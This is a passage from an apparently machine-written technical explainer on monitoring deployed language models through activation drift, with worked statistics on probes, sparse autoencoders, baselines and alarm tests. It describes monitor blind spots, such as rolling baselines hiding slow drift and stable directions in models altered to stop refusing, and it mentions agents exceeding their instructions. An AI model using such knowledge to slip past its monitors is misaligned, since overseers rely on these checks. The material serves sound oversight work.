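# Monitoring deployed AI models through drift in their internal activations: alarms outside the request path and gates inside it

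## What are internal activations, drift, alarms and gates?

Activation monitoring means watching the numbers a deployed AI model computes internally as well as the text it puts out. The operator summarises those numbers over a period it accepts as normal, then compares later traffic with that summary. A difference larger than chance would produce means that something has changed, though the change may be in the customers, the model, the software that serves the model or the measuring instrument. The operator can also use the same numbers to check a single answer, either after the answer has gone out or while holding it back until the check has finished.

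### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current chatbots and coding agents run on transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens (short words, or fragments of longer ones). The network first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position by itself. The layer adds its results to the vector that came in, so that

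*h*(after layer *n*) = *h*(after layer *n* − 1) + what layer *n* computed

where *h* is the vector at one token position. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one.

An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. Training fixes the network's weights, which then stay the same from one request to the next, but activations depend on the input. A question about a lost parcel produces different activations from a question about a forgotten password, so activations carry information about the current request.

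Serving a request has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are all available from the start, and stores intermediate results for reuse. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. During decode, the network produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes one prefill and 299 decode steps. The prompt's activations are available before the user sees any of the answer. The answer's activations are computed token by token, so a check that needs the whole answer has to wait for the last token.

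A customer-support assistant for an online shop might give 100,000 responses a day of 300 tokens each, or 30 million generated tokens. Suppose its model has 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the residual stream takes up about 490 gigabytes a day after a single layer and about 39 terabytes after all 80, excluding the prompts. Storing everything is possible but expensive, and people can't interpret the raw numbers, so the operator needs something smaller and preferably interpretable.

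### Probes and features

One way to reduce an activation to a single number is to use a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that scores activations for one property, such as whether a request is harmful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the usual starting point, which is to collect labelled examples and train a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. The resulting probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

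Suppose an activation has only four numbers, (3.16, 3.88, 1.20, 1.60). A probe for "this customer is about to complain" might have the weights (0, 0, 1, 1) and the constant −3. Then *z* is 1.20 + 1.60 − 3 = −0.20, and the score is 0.45. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe would not flag this customer. The score discards everything else in the vector, and detecting a second property requires a second probe with its own labelled examples.

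A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained, without labels, to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of activations and often matches a concept that people recognise. Training balances rebuilding the original vector accurately against using few features. A feature "fires" when its value is above zero.

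Here is the same four-number activation with a dictionary of six features with invented names. To match the activation against a feature, the toy SAE multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the products. It sets any match below 0.5 to zero.

| Feature | Direction | Match | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund request | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| angry tone | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
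| delivery address | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |
| password reset | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 0 |
| product comparison | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.56 | 0 |
| thanks | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.16 | 0 |

Two features fire. To rebuild the vector, the SAE multiplies each active direction by its value and adds the results: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.00, 4.00, 1.20, 1.60). This differs from the original by a remainder of (0.16, −0.12, 0, 0), which in this example is the weak trace of "delivery address" that the threshold removed. Real SAEs learn separate directions for detecting a feature and for rebuilding the vector, but they leave the same kind of remainder. A monitor that counts features cannot detect a change that occurs only in the remainder.

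The support assistant's SAE has 65,536 features at one layer, eight for every number in the activation vector. To name a feature, people or other models examine the texts on which it fires and propose a description, but this doesn't work for some features. An operator can still count how often a feature fires without knowing what it represents, and so can see that feature 20,417 fires twice as often as last month. The operator will want to know what the feature represents before paging an engineer.

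### One response or many

Activations can help answer two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a particular response is bad. This question has a right answer, at least in principle, and a person who read the response carefully could usually give it. The second is whether usage of a feature has changed, which depends on many requests and can't be settled by reading just one.

Suppose the refund feature normally fires in 4 per cent of the assistant's responses, or 4,000 a day, and yesterday it fired in 6,000. Those responses may all be correct, perhaps because the shop recalled a kettle and more customers asked for refunds. An alarm on daily rates will not detect a serious failure in a single response, such as giving one customer another customer's home address, because one response can change the share in which a feature fires by at most one in 100,000.

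So a good detector of bad responses may be a poor detector of change, and vice versa. But the same probe can do both. If it scores every response for harmfulness, each score applies to one request, and the operator can also track the share of responses flagged each day across all traffic.

Drift is a change in the distribution of a measured quantity relative to its baseline, whether or not it does harm. The baseline is a stored set of statistics on internal feature usage, taken from a period or a set of prompts that the operator accepts as normal. The window is the batch of recent responses that the operator compares with the baseline. For the support assistant, a one-day window holds 100,000 responses, and a one-hour window holds a little over 4,000 on average. Ordinary traffic varies with the season and the news, so an operator may also run fixed test prompts, sending the same set at intervals.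 If the activations on those prompts change, the cause must be the model or its serving system.

Drift can be measured without anyone deciding which responses were good. This is useful because such labels are hard to get once a system is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which gathered practitioners' complaints for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that labels arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. Feature counts can be compared without labels, but on its own the comparison shows only that the counts differ, not whether the difference is harmful.

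### Alarms outside the path, gates inside it

The critical path consists of the steps that must finish before the user receives an answer or an action is carried out. It includes prefill and decode. An out-of-band monitor runs outside the critical path. It reads a copy of the signal and never delays the answer, so it can only raise an alarm. An in-path gate is a check on the critical path that determines whether the answer or action goes ahead. If the support assistant can issue refunds, the shop might use both, with a gate that checks the refund but lets the accompanying text through, and a monitor that counts features in the background.

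A probe that checks a single response can run inside or outside the request path, because its calculation is the same in both places. Drift alarms belong outside it. A change in the refund feature across yesterday's traffic is no reason to block the next customer's response in particular, and the sensible reactions (investigating the cause or going back to the previous version of the model) require people and time.

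The AI laboratories' own practice shows how late an out-of-band monitor can be. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how large developers monitor their internal coding agents. OpenAI says that a frontier reasoning model reviews about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of some 30 minutes. Anthropic also reviews sessions after they end, and its staff read roughly thirty summaries a week. A risk score can therefore arrive when the code is already part of the product. These monitors use a language model as the reviewer rather than feature counts, but any monitor that runs after the event can limit how long a problem lasts and cannot prevent the first instance.

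A gate can prevent the first instance, but it makes the user wait longer. Engineers measure the wait in two parts. Time to first token is the time between the user sending the request and the first token appearing, including any queueing and prefill. Delay per token is the gap between tokens during decode. Suppose the support assistant has a time to first token of 0.4 seconds and a delay per token of 25 milliseconds (invented but ordinary figures). The customer can then start reading after 0.4 seconds and sees the last of the 300 tokens after about 7.9 seconds.

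- A check on the prompt that takes 50 milliseconds, and that must finish before the first token goes out, moves the first token from 0.40 to 0.45 seconds and leaves the later gaps alone.
- A check that adds 1 millisecond to every decode step lengthens the whole answer by about 0.3 seconds, spread so thinly that few customers would notice.
- A check that must see the complete answer before releasing any of it moves the first visible word to 7.9 seconds or later, even if the check itself takes no time at all.

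An average can hide a small number of very slow responses, so engineers report delays as percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median delay, 90 per cent within the 90th-percentile delay and 99 per cent within the 99th. At 100,000 responses a day, 1,000 take longer than the 99th-percentile delay. If these slow responses occur at random, a customer who exchanges ten messages with the assistant has nearly a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one. A gate may well add 10 milliseconds at the median but two seconds at the 99th percentile, for instance when its server is overloaded. The operator then has to choose how long to wait for the gate's result before doing something else.

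### Who can read activations, and how far practice has come

Only a party that runs a model's weights can read its activations. A company that buys access to a closed model through a programming interface sends text and gets text back, sometimes with token probabilities. The activations stay on the provider's machines, where the provider can read them. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) on hardware they control can also read its activations. A customer of a closed model could pass the same conversation through an open model and read the activations there. This would show how the open model processes the text, but it would miss any change inside the closed model that the company's own customers are using. The online shop in the example must therefore host its model itself or persuade its supplier to do the monitoring.

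Some developers already read activations in their own systems. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI described a monitoring system in October 2026 that uses activation probes as its first layer. The probes are cheap to run and deliberately oversensitive, and more expensive reviewers examine what they flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes let through, to find out what the probes miss. This is request-level monitoring, aimed at agents that exceed their instructions.

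Lack of access is a recognised problem for those outside. In NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into model properties among the gaps that affect every kind of monitoring. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. This material shows what practitioners find missing but does not measure how well any monitor works. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". On whether a system continues to work as intended, it lists setting baselines and thresholds as a gap and detecting drift as a barrier. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

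The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was no more confident nine months later. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI writes that many monitoring techniques are new, that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. The primer defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. In a companion paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report evidence that monitorability has begun to decline. They tracked the properties that make agents monitorable through their pre-release tests of frontier models and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. They note that it is now common to have a language model monitor an agent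 by reviewing its actions, its written reasoning or both. Activations are a different source of evidence, since a probe or an SAE does not depend on what the model writes down, but whether they give earlier or more reliable warning has to be measured.

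## What goes into a baseline, and when must it be rebuilt?

Before storing a baseline, the operator has to decide what to record, at which layer and token position, and from which traffic or test prompts. These choices limit which changes the monitor can later detect. They also tie the baseline to one version of the model, so the operator needs a rule for replacing the baseline.

### What to record

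The simplest units to record are the network's own neurons. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded them for image classifiers, with self-driving cars in mind. After training, they passed the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, they stored a pattern showing which neurons in a layer near the output had values above zero. In operation, the monitor compared each new pattern with the stored patterns for the predicted class, and raised a warning if all of them differed from it in more than γ neurons.

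A small γ can make the baseline so narrow that the monitor flags ordinary inputs. On handwritten digits, a monitor that required an exact match (γ = 0) flagged 7.66 per cent of validation images, and the network had misclassified 10.7 per cent of those. With γ = 2, the monitor flagged only 0.6 per cent, and the network had misclassified 31.66 per cent of those, compared with an overall error rate of 1.19 per cent. On traffic signs, where Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop sign and a quarter of an 84-neuron layer, a monitor requiring an exact match flagged almost a third of the images.

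They also suggested that frequent unseen patterns would indicate a shift in the data, an early form of drift monitoring. But their storage method worked for only about 200 neurons. And a set of patterns records only whether a pattern has occurred, so it can't show that a familiar pattern has become twice as common. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) stored two bits per neuron, enough to record which of four intervals the neuron's value fell in. The drawback, according to the overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), is that the number of differing bits no longer has a physical meaning when each neuron has several bits.

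Language models pose a further difficulty because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Weights to Features* while looking for a way to fine-tune a model on one task after another without losing earlier skills. They tested how well a linear rule could separate the units relevant to a task from the rest. The AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) was 0.87 to 0.88 for SAE features and 0.50, which is chance, for neurons.

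Probe scores take the least space to record, at one number per response and property, but they cover only properties that somebody has trained a probe for. Trait directions are similar and need less preparation. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner built from 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner subtracts the average activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones and stores the resulting direction. A later check passes if the new direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the stored one (1 means the same direction) and the separation between the two groups of prompts has changed by less than 20 per cent.

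A model's behaviour can change while a few chosen directions in its activations stay the same. One of Messenger's test models, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, kept both the direction and the separation but had a compliance rate of 97 per cent on 20 harmful requests.

SAE features cover thousands of concepts that nobody has to name in advance, but they lose some of the information in the activations. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original activations of an image model reached an F1 score of 0.998 (1 is perfect), while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 and 0.752 for two types of SAE. Part of the gap is due to the classifier having more supervision. For the support assistant, it makes sense to record feature counts plus the scores of any probes the shop already runs for known risks.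 Both come from the same activations, and a probe may pick up something that the SAE misses.

### Which layer and which tokens

Later layers tend to hold more abstract information, which is why Cheng and colleagues worked near the output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) supports that choice for images. The active SAE concepts fitted familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. But a difference at a late layer may have started in an earlier one.

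Messenger's scanner tries the layers between 40 and 80 per cent of the model's depth and keeps the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. In the support assistant's 80-layer model, that would mean layers 32 to 64. But a modification may not be most visible at the layer that best separates two concepts. Messenger compared Google's Gemma 2 9B with a version altered to stop it refusing. At the layer the scanner would have picked, the direction's similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15 per cent, both within the limits. Messenger counts the model as detected because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 at other layers. This is a good reason to keep baselines at two or three layers, although each layer needs its own SAE.

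Recording activations only at the last token of the prompt takes the fewest resources. It gives one vector per request, before the answer begins, and Messenger's scanner uses this position. A change in how the model writes its answers may not show up there, so a monitor of the support assistant should also count features over the answer's tokens. Ning and colleagues exclude chat-format markers, padding and the end-of-sequence token when they average, so that the average covers only the text itself.

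An operator can build the baseline from saved conversations by passing each one through the model in a single prefill, instead of collecting the answers' activations during generation. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) relies on the fact that a token's hidden state follows from the same computation whether the model reads the token in prefill or generates it in decode. Prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

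### Live traffic or fixed test prompts

A baseline from live traffic moves when the customers do. Fixed test prompts avoid this, and they also allow a finer comparison. Because the text is the same each time, the operator can compare a feature token by token. Ning and colleagues define the drift of feature *i* as

*d*ᵢ = average over tokens of | value of feature *i* now − its reference value |

Suppose a feature had the values 0, 5 and 1 on three tokens and now has 0, 4 and 2 on the same tokens. Its mean is 2 both times, so comparing the means shows no change. Averaging the absolute change on each token gives a drift of (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

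This works only if the text is identical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one input to the same model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different outputs. From the first token that differs, the activations belong to different texts. The operator should therefore read the activations on the prompt alone, or append a stored answer to each prompt and have the model read it rather than write a new one.

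A small set of prompts can show that something has changed, but it leaves much uncertainty about other prompts. Scanning the same model twice with the same 16 prompt pairs gave exactly the same result. But when Messenger repeatedly resampled those pairs, the 95 per cent intervals for the separation had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, nearly as large as the pass mark of 3.5.

To keep rare features in the baseline, the operator should run the SAE on every token and average afterwards. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used 115 neutral prompts to follow a model through fine-tuning, and averaged the activations over all the prompts before passing the average through an SAE with 256 features. This produces a very compact record, but a feature that responds to only one of the 115 prompts may fall below its threshold in the average.

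Operators also need to divide live traffic into slices, such as language, channel and type of request. Suppose the refund feature fires in 10 per cent of responses in the shop's phone app and 2 per cent on its website. If the app's share of traffic grows from a quarter to a half, the overall rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent with no change in either channel. Typing errors can also change feature activity. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added them to the input of a small GPT-2 model and counted the distinct SAE features that fired. With an error in every word, the count rose by nearly 30 per cent on average. A shift from desktop to phone keyboards could therefore look like a change in the model if it brought more typing errors.

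Slicing leaves less data on rare features in each slice. A feature that fires in 1 of 10,000 responses appears ten times a day across the assistant's 100,000 daily responses, but only once every two days in each of 20 equal slices. So a few large slices are usually more useful than a hundred small ones.

### The statistics and their size

For each feature and slice, the operator needs three statistics. The firing rate is the share of responses in which the feature exceeds zero at any token. The mean and variance when active describe how strongly it fires, using its largest value in each of those responses. If the refund feature fires in 4 of 100 responses, with values 4, 5, 5 and 6, its firing rate is 4 per cent, its mean is 5 and its variance is 0.5. The operator can use the mean to detect a feature that fires as often as before but half as strongly.

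It is easier to store the count, the sum and the sum of squares, then compute all three statistics from these and the number of responses. Hourly counts and sums can be added to give daily ones, so the operator can choose the window later.

| Record for the support assistant | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, one layer, one day | 30 million tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes | about 490 GB |
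| Three statistics per feature, one slice | 65,536 features × 3 × 4 bytes | about 0.8 MB |
| Co-firing counts for all pairs of features, one slice | 2.1 billion pairs × 4 bytes | about 8.6 GB |
| Co-firing counts for 1,000 chosen features, one slice | 499,500 pairs × 4 bytes | about 2 MB |

The statistics take up about 1/600,000 as much space as the raw activations. With 20 slices, a year of daily statistics comes to less than 6 gigabytes, so there is no need to delete old ones.

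Co-firing counts record how often two features fire in the same response. They are optional, but they can reveal changes that don't show up in the rates of individual features. For example, "refund request" and "angry tone" might each keep firing in 4 per cent of responses but start firing in the same ones, because the customers asking for refunds are now angry. Counting all pairs takes a lot of computation, so the operator would choose perhaps a thousand features whose combinations matter.

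### Fingerprints of the served model

A fingerprint is a compact record of activations that lets someone check which model produced an answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes one for customers who rent an open-weight model from a provider and want to check that they are getting what they paid for. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations and encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial. The polynomial takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for the full activation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used in the tests. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in one prefill and compares the values.

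A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. Ong and colleagues accept the fingerprint if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree and the mantissas are close. In their tests, at most 28 exponents disagreed when the same model ran on different hardware and software, compared with at least 125 when the model was different. The method made no errors in these tests, but they expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

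*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with answers generated on strangers' computers, where TOPLOC checked that those computers ran the right model. TOPLOC checked answers up to 100 times as fast as they were generated, and it could save more time by checking only a random sample.

Karvonen and colleagues instead have the provider and verifier each multiply their copy of the activation by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to 2, 8 or 32 while roughly preserving distances. The distance between the two results is then measured. In tests on three models, two output tokens were enough to detect that a provider had cut the weights to 4 bits each, with an AUC above 0.999. A related method that compares only the output tokens needed about 300 of them.

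These tests detect that the model is different but don't identify which concepts changed. For drift monitoring, a fingerprint is useful as a label on the baseline. If the fingerprints on the fixed test prompts no longer match, the operator knows the comparison involves two different models and can check the feature statistics to see what changed.

### What the records reveal about customers

Raw activations are private data in much the same way as the conversations. Each vector belongs to one request, and small changes to the text clearly alter it. When Ong and colleagues added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 of the 128 exponents no longer matched. Someone with the stored activations and the model's weights can therefore test a guess about what a customer wrote by running the guessed text and comparing the activations. A fingerprint allows the same test, despite its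 small size. Raw activations and fingerprints both need the same access controls and deletion dates as the transcripts.

The feature statistics combine data from many customers, so a total of 4,000 refund responses doesn't identify any of the people who sent them. This protection is weaker in small slices. If a slice holds three Norwegian conversations and a feature for medical conditions fired in one, a colleague who knows the customers may guess whose it was. The operator can avoid this by merging slices that fall below a minimum size.

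### The noise floor

Activations vary a little even when the model and the text stay the same. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, on the type of chip and on the software. Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation, according to Karvonen and colleagues. These models send each token through only some parts of the network, and other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which parts.

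Small values are the least likely to match exactly. Ong and colleagues compared exponents at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 answers and found that about 99 per cent matched among the 64 largest values of each activation, compared with about 91 per cent among all 4,096 values. In an SAE, a rounding error can similarly switch off a feature that is just above its threshold. Both teams measured raw activations and tokens, so the operator has to measure the noise in its own feature counts.

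The operator can measure how much the activations vary without drift by running the fixed test prompts many times on the unchanged model, at busy and quiet hours and on every type of hardware in use. The spread of the results is the noise floor, which the operator should store with the baseline. A later difference within that spread is not evidence of drift. Live traffic has a much higher noise floor, which the operator can estimate by comparing ordinary weeks.

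Accepting too much variation as normal makes the monitor less sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from several acceptable set-ups to define the normal range. For one of their three models, a mixture-of-experts model, one software package differed from the others by about as much as a deliberate reduction in the precision of stored intermediate results, so they left that package out of the main comparison. Even then, their main token-based score could not reliably detect the smallest faults in that model, such as a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It could do so once the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's. They also suggest a simpler way to set the limit, which is to measure the effect of a small, tolerable change on one reference set-up and treat any larger difference as a fault.

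### When the model is updated

A baseline describes the model that produced it, and operators update their models often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and distinguishing requests that the model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in 12 ways and measured the probes again on the same test prompts.

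Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Three of those kept the added weights separate, three merged the same weights into the model, and one (QLoRA) trained added weights on top of a quantized model. With six layers and five versions of each probe, the design had 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them because some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available.

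| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
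| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning often harmed the probes, but quantization rarely did. Merging made almost no difference, so the harm came from the change in the weights, not from how the system served them. The harm also varied by property, with 57 per cent of the personal-information cells losing at least 0.05, compared with 8 per cent of the refusal cells. Some of this is unsurprising, since some of the fine-tuning had taught the models to remove personal information.

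AUC may understate the practical loss. Operators usually set a probe to raise few false alarms, and at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of cases the high-stakes probe caught fell by about 12 percentage points after an update, although its median AUC fell by only 0.014. Using probes that read only the prompt may also understate the loss. In a side test of 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

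The 2,520 cells are less independent than they look, because they come from two fairly small models with four distinct fine-tunes each. The high-stakes prompts are also synthetic. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a larger model.

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance, so most of the information the probes needed was still there. The activations had moved, and the old probes were reading them along the wrong direction. Duan corrected for the shift without labels by passing the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the matching old ones. The system then applies this map to every new activation before the old probe reads it.

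Duan tested the repair on a separate grid of 216 cells, and it met the study's standard in all 111 that needed it. That standard was lenient, requiring a repair only to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. The personal-information probes returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depends on correctly pairing old and new activations.

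An operator with many probes may not have time to recheck them all. Duan trained a model to predict which would fail, from facts known before the update. When 30 per cent of the cells could be rechecked, choosing them with this predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. The predictor only narrowly beat the best simple method on an AI model it hadn't been trained on, which is the case a new operator would face.

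Duan didn't test feature counts, but an SAE also reads fixed directions, so fine-tuning can make its feature counts unreliable in the same way. The repair, a map that makes new activations resemble old ones, removes some of the difference a drift monitor is meant to detect. After fine-tuning, the operator should therefore run the fixed test prompts and record how far the features moved, then decide whether to accept the new model, and only then build a new baseline. To repair the probes, the operator also needs the old model or its saved activations on the alignment prompts.

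After quantization, running the fixed prompts may be enough. Messenger found that reducing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits changed the separation of its safety concepts by at most 4.4 per cent, well inside the 20 per cent limit. New hardware requires measuring the noise floor again. A rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) requires a new live-traffic baseline, even if the weights are the same. Retraining the SAE makes all the old statistics unusable, because feature 20,417 in the new dictionary is unrelated to feature 20,417 in the old one.

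### Fixed and rolling baselines

A baseline built from live traffic goes out of date even if the model doesn't change. The shop adds products and customers start their Christmas shopping, so by December a monitor using a fixed baseline from March starts to raise alarms about ordinary business. The obvious remedy is a rolling baseline, which covers the most recent period, such as the last seven days.

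A rolling baseline can hide slow drift. Suppose the refund feature's firing rate starts at 4 per cent and grows by 1 per cent of its value each day, and the operator investigates any rate that differs from the baseline by more than 20 per cent of the baseline. Each day's rate is only about 4 per cent above the average of the previous seven days, so the rolling comparison never raises an alarm. After 90 days, the feature fires in nearly 10 per cent of responses. Comparison with a fixed baseline of 4 per cent would have raised an alarm on day 19.

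An alarm that uses a rolling baseline detects a sudden fault, but if nobody repairs the fault within a week, the faulty period becomes the baseline. The alarm then stops, and the eventual repair sets it off again. The operator should leave periods with known faults out of the rolling baseline.

Because the statistics are small, the shop can keep both a fixed and a rolling baseline. If today's traffic differs from the rolling baseline, something changed recently, and the engineers can look through the last few days' releases. If it differs only from the fixed one, the change has built up over weeks, and someone should find out whether the customers or the model changed, which the fixed test prompts can help determine. Once a person has reviewed and accepted the change, the operator can freeze a new fixed baseline and keep the old one. Replacing the fixed baseline automatically every month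 would turn it into a slower rolling baseline, which could also miss gradual change.

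## How is live traffic compared with the baseline?

The baseline gives each feature's firing rate, and the latest window gives a count of its firings. The simplest method calculates how likely that count would be if the rate had not changed. Other methods compare histograms, whole vectors or the order of the features, and each can miss changes that another would detect.

### Testing one feature's firing rate

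Suppose a feature normally fires in 0.2 per cent of the support assistant's responses. In a window of 10,000 responses the operator expects it to fire in 20, but it fires in 45. If the rate is still *p* = 0.002 and the responses are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998) = 4.47. A quick test measures the excess in standard deviations:

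*z* = (45 − 20) / 4.47 = 5.6

The one-sided p-value is the probability of a count at least this high if nothing has changed. The exact binomial probability of 45 or more is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, more than 90 times the 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ or so given by a normal approximation. The approximation is too low because the count of a rare event is skewed, with a longer upper tail than the normal distribution.

The difference matters because the operator runs this test on 65,536 features. With the common cut-off of 0.05, up to 3,300 features would raise an alarm in every window even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1 per cent, the cut-off is 0.01 / 65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. At that cut-off, the normal approximation raises an alarm and the exact test does not.

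The exact test is the reliable one. With 65,536 features, the probability that at least one has a p-value as low as 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ by chance can be nearly 7 per cent per window. At ten windows a day, such a result could occur every day and a half on average.

The operator can make the test more sensitive by using a longer window or watching fewer features. This table gives the smallest count that raises an alarm in the exact test for a feature that normally fires in 0.2 per cent of responses.

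| Responses in window | Features tested | Expected count | Cut-off for p | Count that raises an alarm | As a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65,536 | 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 48 | 0.48% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 40 | 0.40% |
| 100,000 | 65,536 | 200 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 277 | 0.28% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 256 | 0.26% |

If the feature is on a list of 100 that the operator chose before looking at the window, 45 firings are enough for an alarm. Picking the 100 features that moved most afterwards would bring the false alarms back. The operator can instead keep testing every feature and wait for more responses. If the rate stays at 0.45 per cent for 20,000 responses, the count reaches 90, compared with an expected 40, and the p-value falls to about 7 × 10⁻¹².

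A longer window also dilutes short faults. If the rate returns to normal after the first 10,000 responses, the day's count will be about 225, well below the 277 needed.

It is hard to detect when a rare feature starts firing less often. With the same cut-off, a feature that the operator expects to fire fewer than 16 times in a window can stop firing without raising an alarm, because a count of zero is still too likely to occur by chance.

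The calculation also treats the baseline rate as exact. If the 0.2 per cent came from a single earlier window with 20 firings, a test that allows for chance in both counts gives weaker evidence of a difference, with a p-value of about 0.001. A baseline built from a month of traffic largely avoids this problem.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption. One angry customer may send ten messages in a row, and a product recall can bring thousands of similar requests. If the variance across ordinary windows is three times the binomial variance, *z* falls from 5.6 to 3.2. The operator should therefore compare the excess with the noise floor measured on ordinary traffic. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) notes that neighbouring tokens depend strongly on each other, which is a good reason to count responses rather than tokens.

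### Accumulating small deviations with CUSUM

A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent would seldom trigger the test on 10,000 responses, because the average count would be 30 and the chance of reaching the threshold of 48 is about 1 in 700. A one-day window would detect the rise about 91 per cent of the time, but only at the end of the day.

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) is a sequential test, which means that the operator updates it as data arrive instead of starting afresh with each window. It keeps a running total:

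*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + count − *k*)

The allowance *k* lies between the normal count and the smallest count worth detecting. In normal traffic most counts are below *k*, so *S* keeps returning to zero, but it climbs after a lasting rise in the counts. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

For this feature, the operator might choose *k* = 25, halfway between 20 and 30, and *h* = 37. In the invented series below, the rate rises to 0.3 per cent in window 3.

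| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
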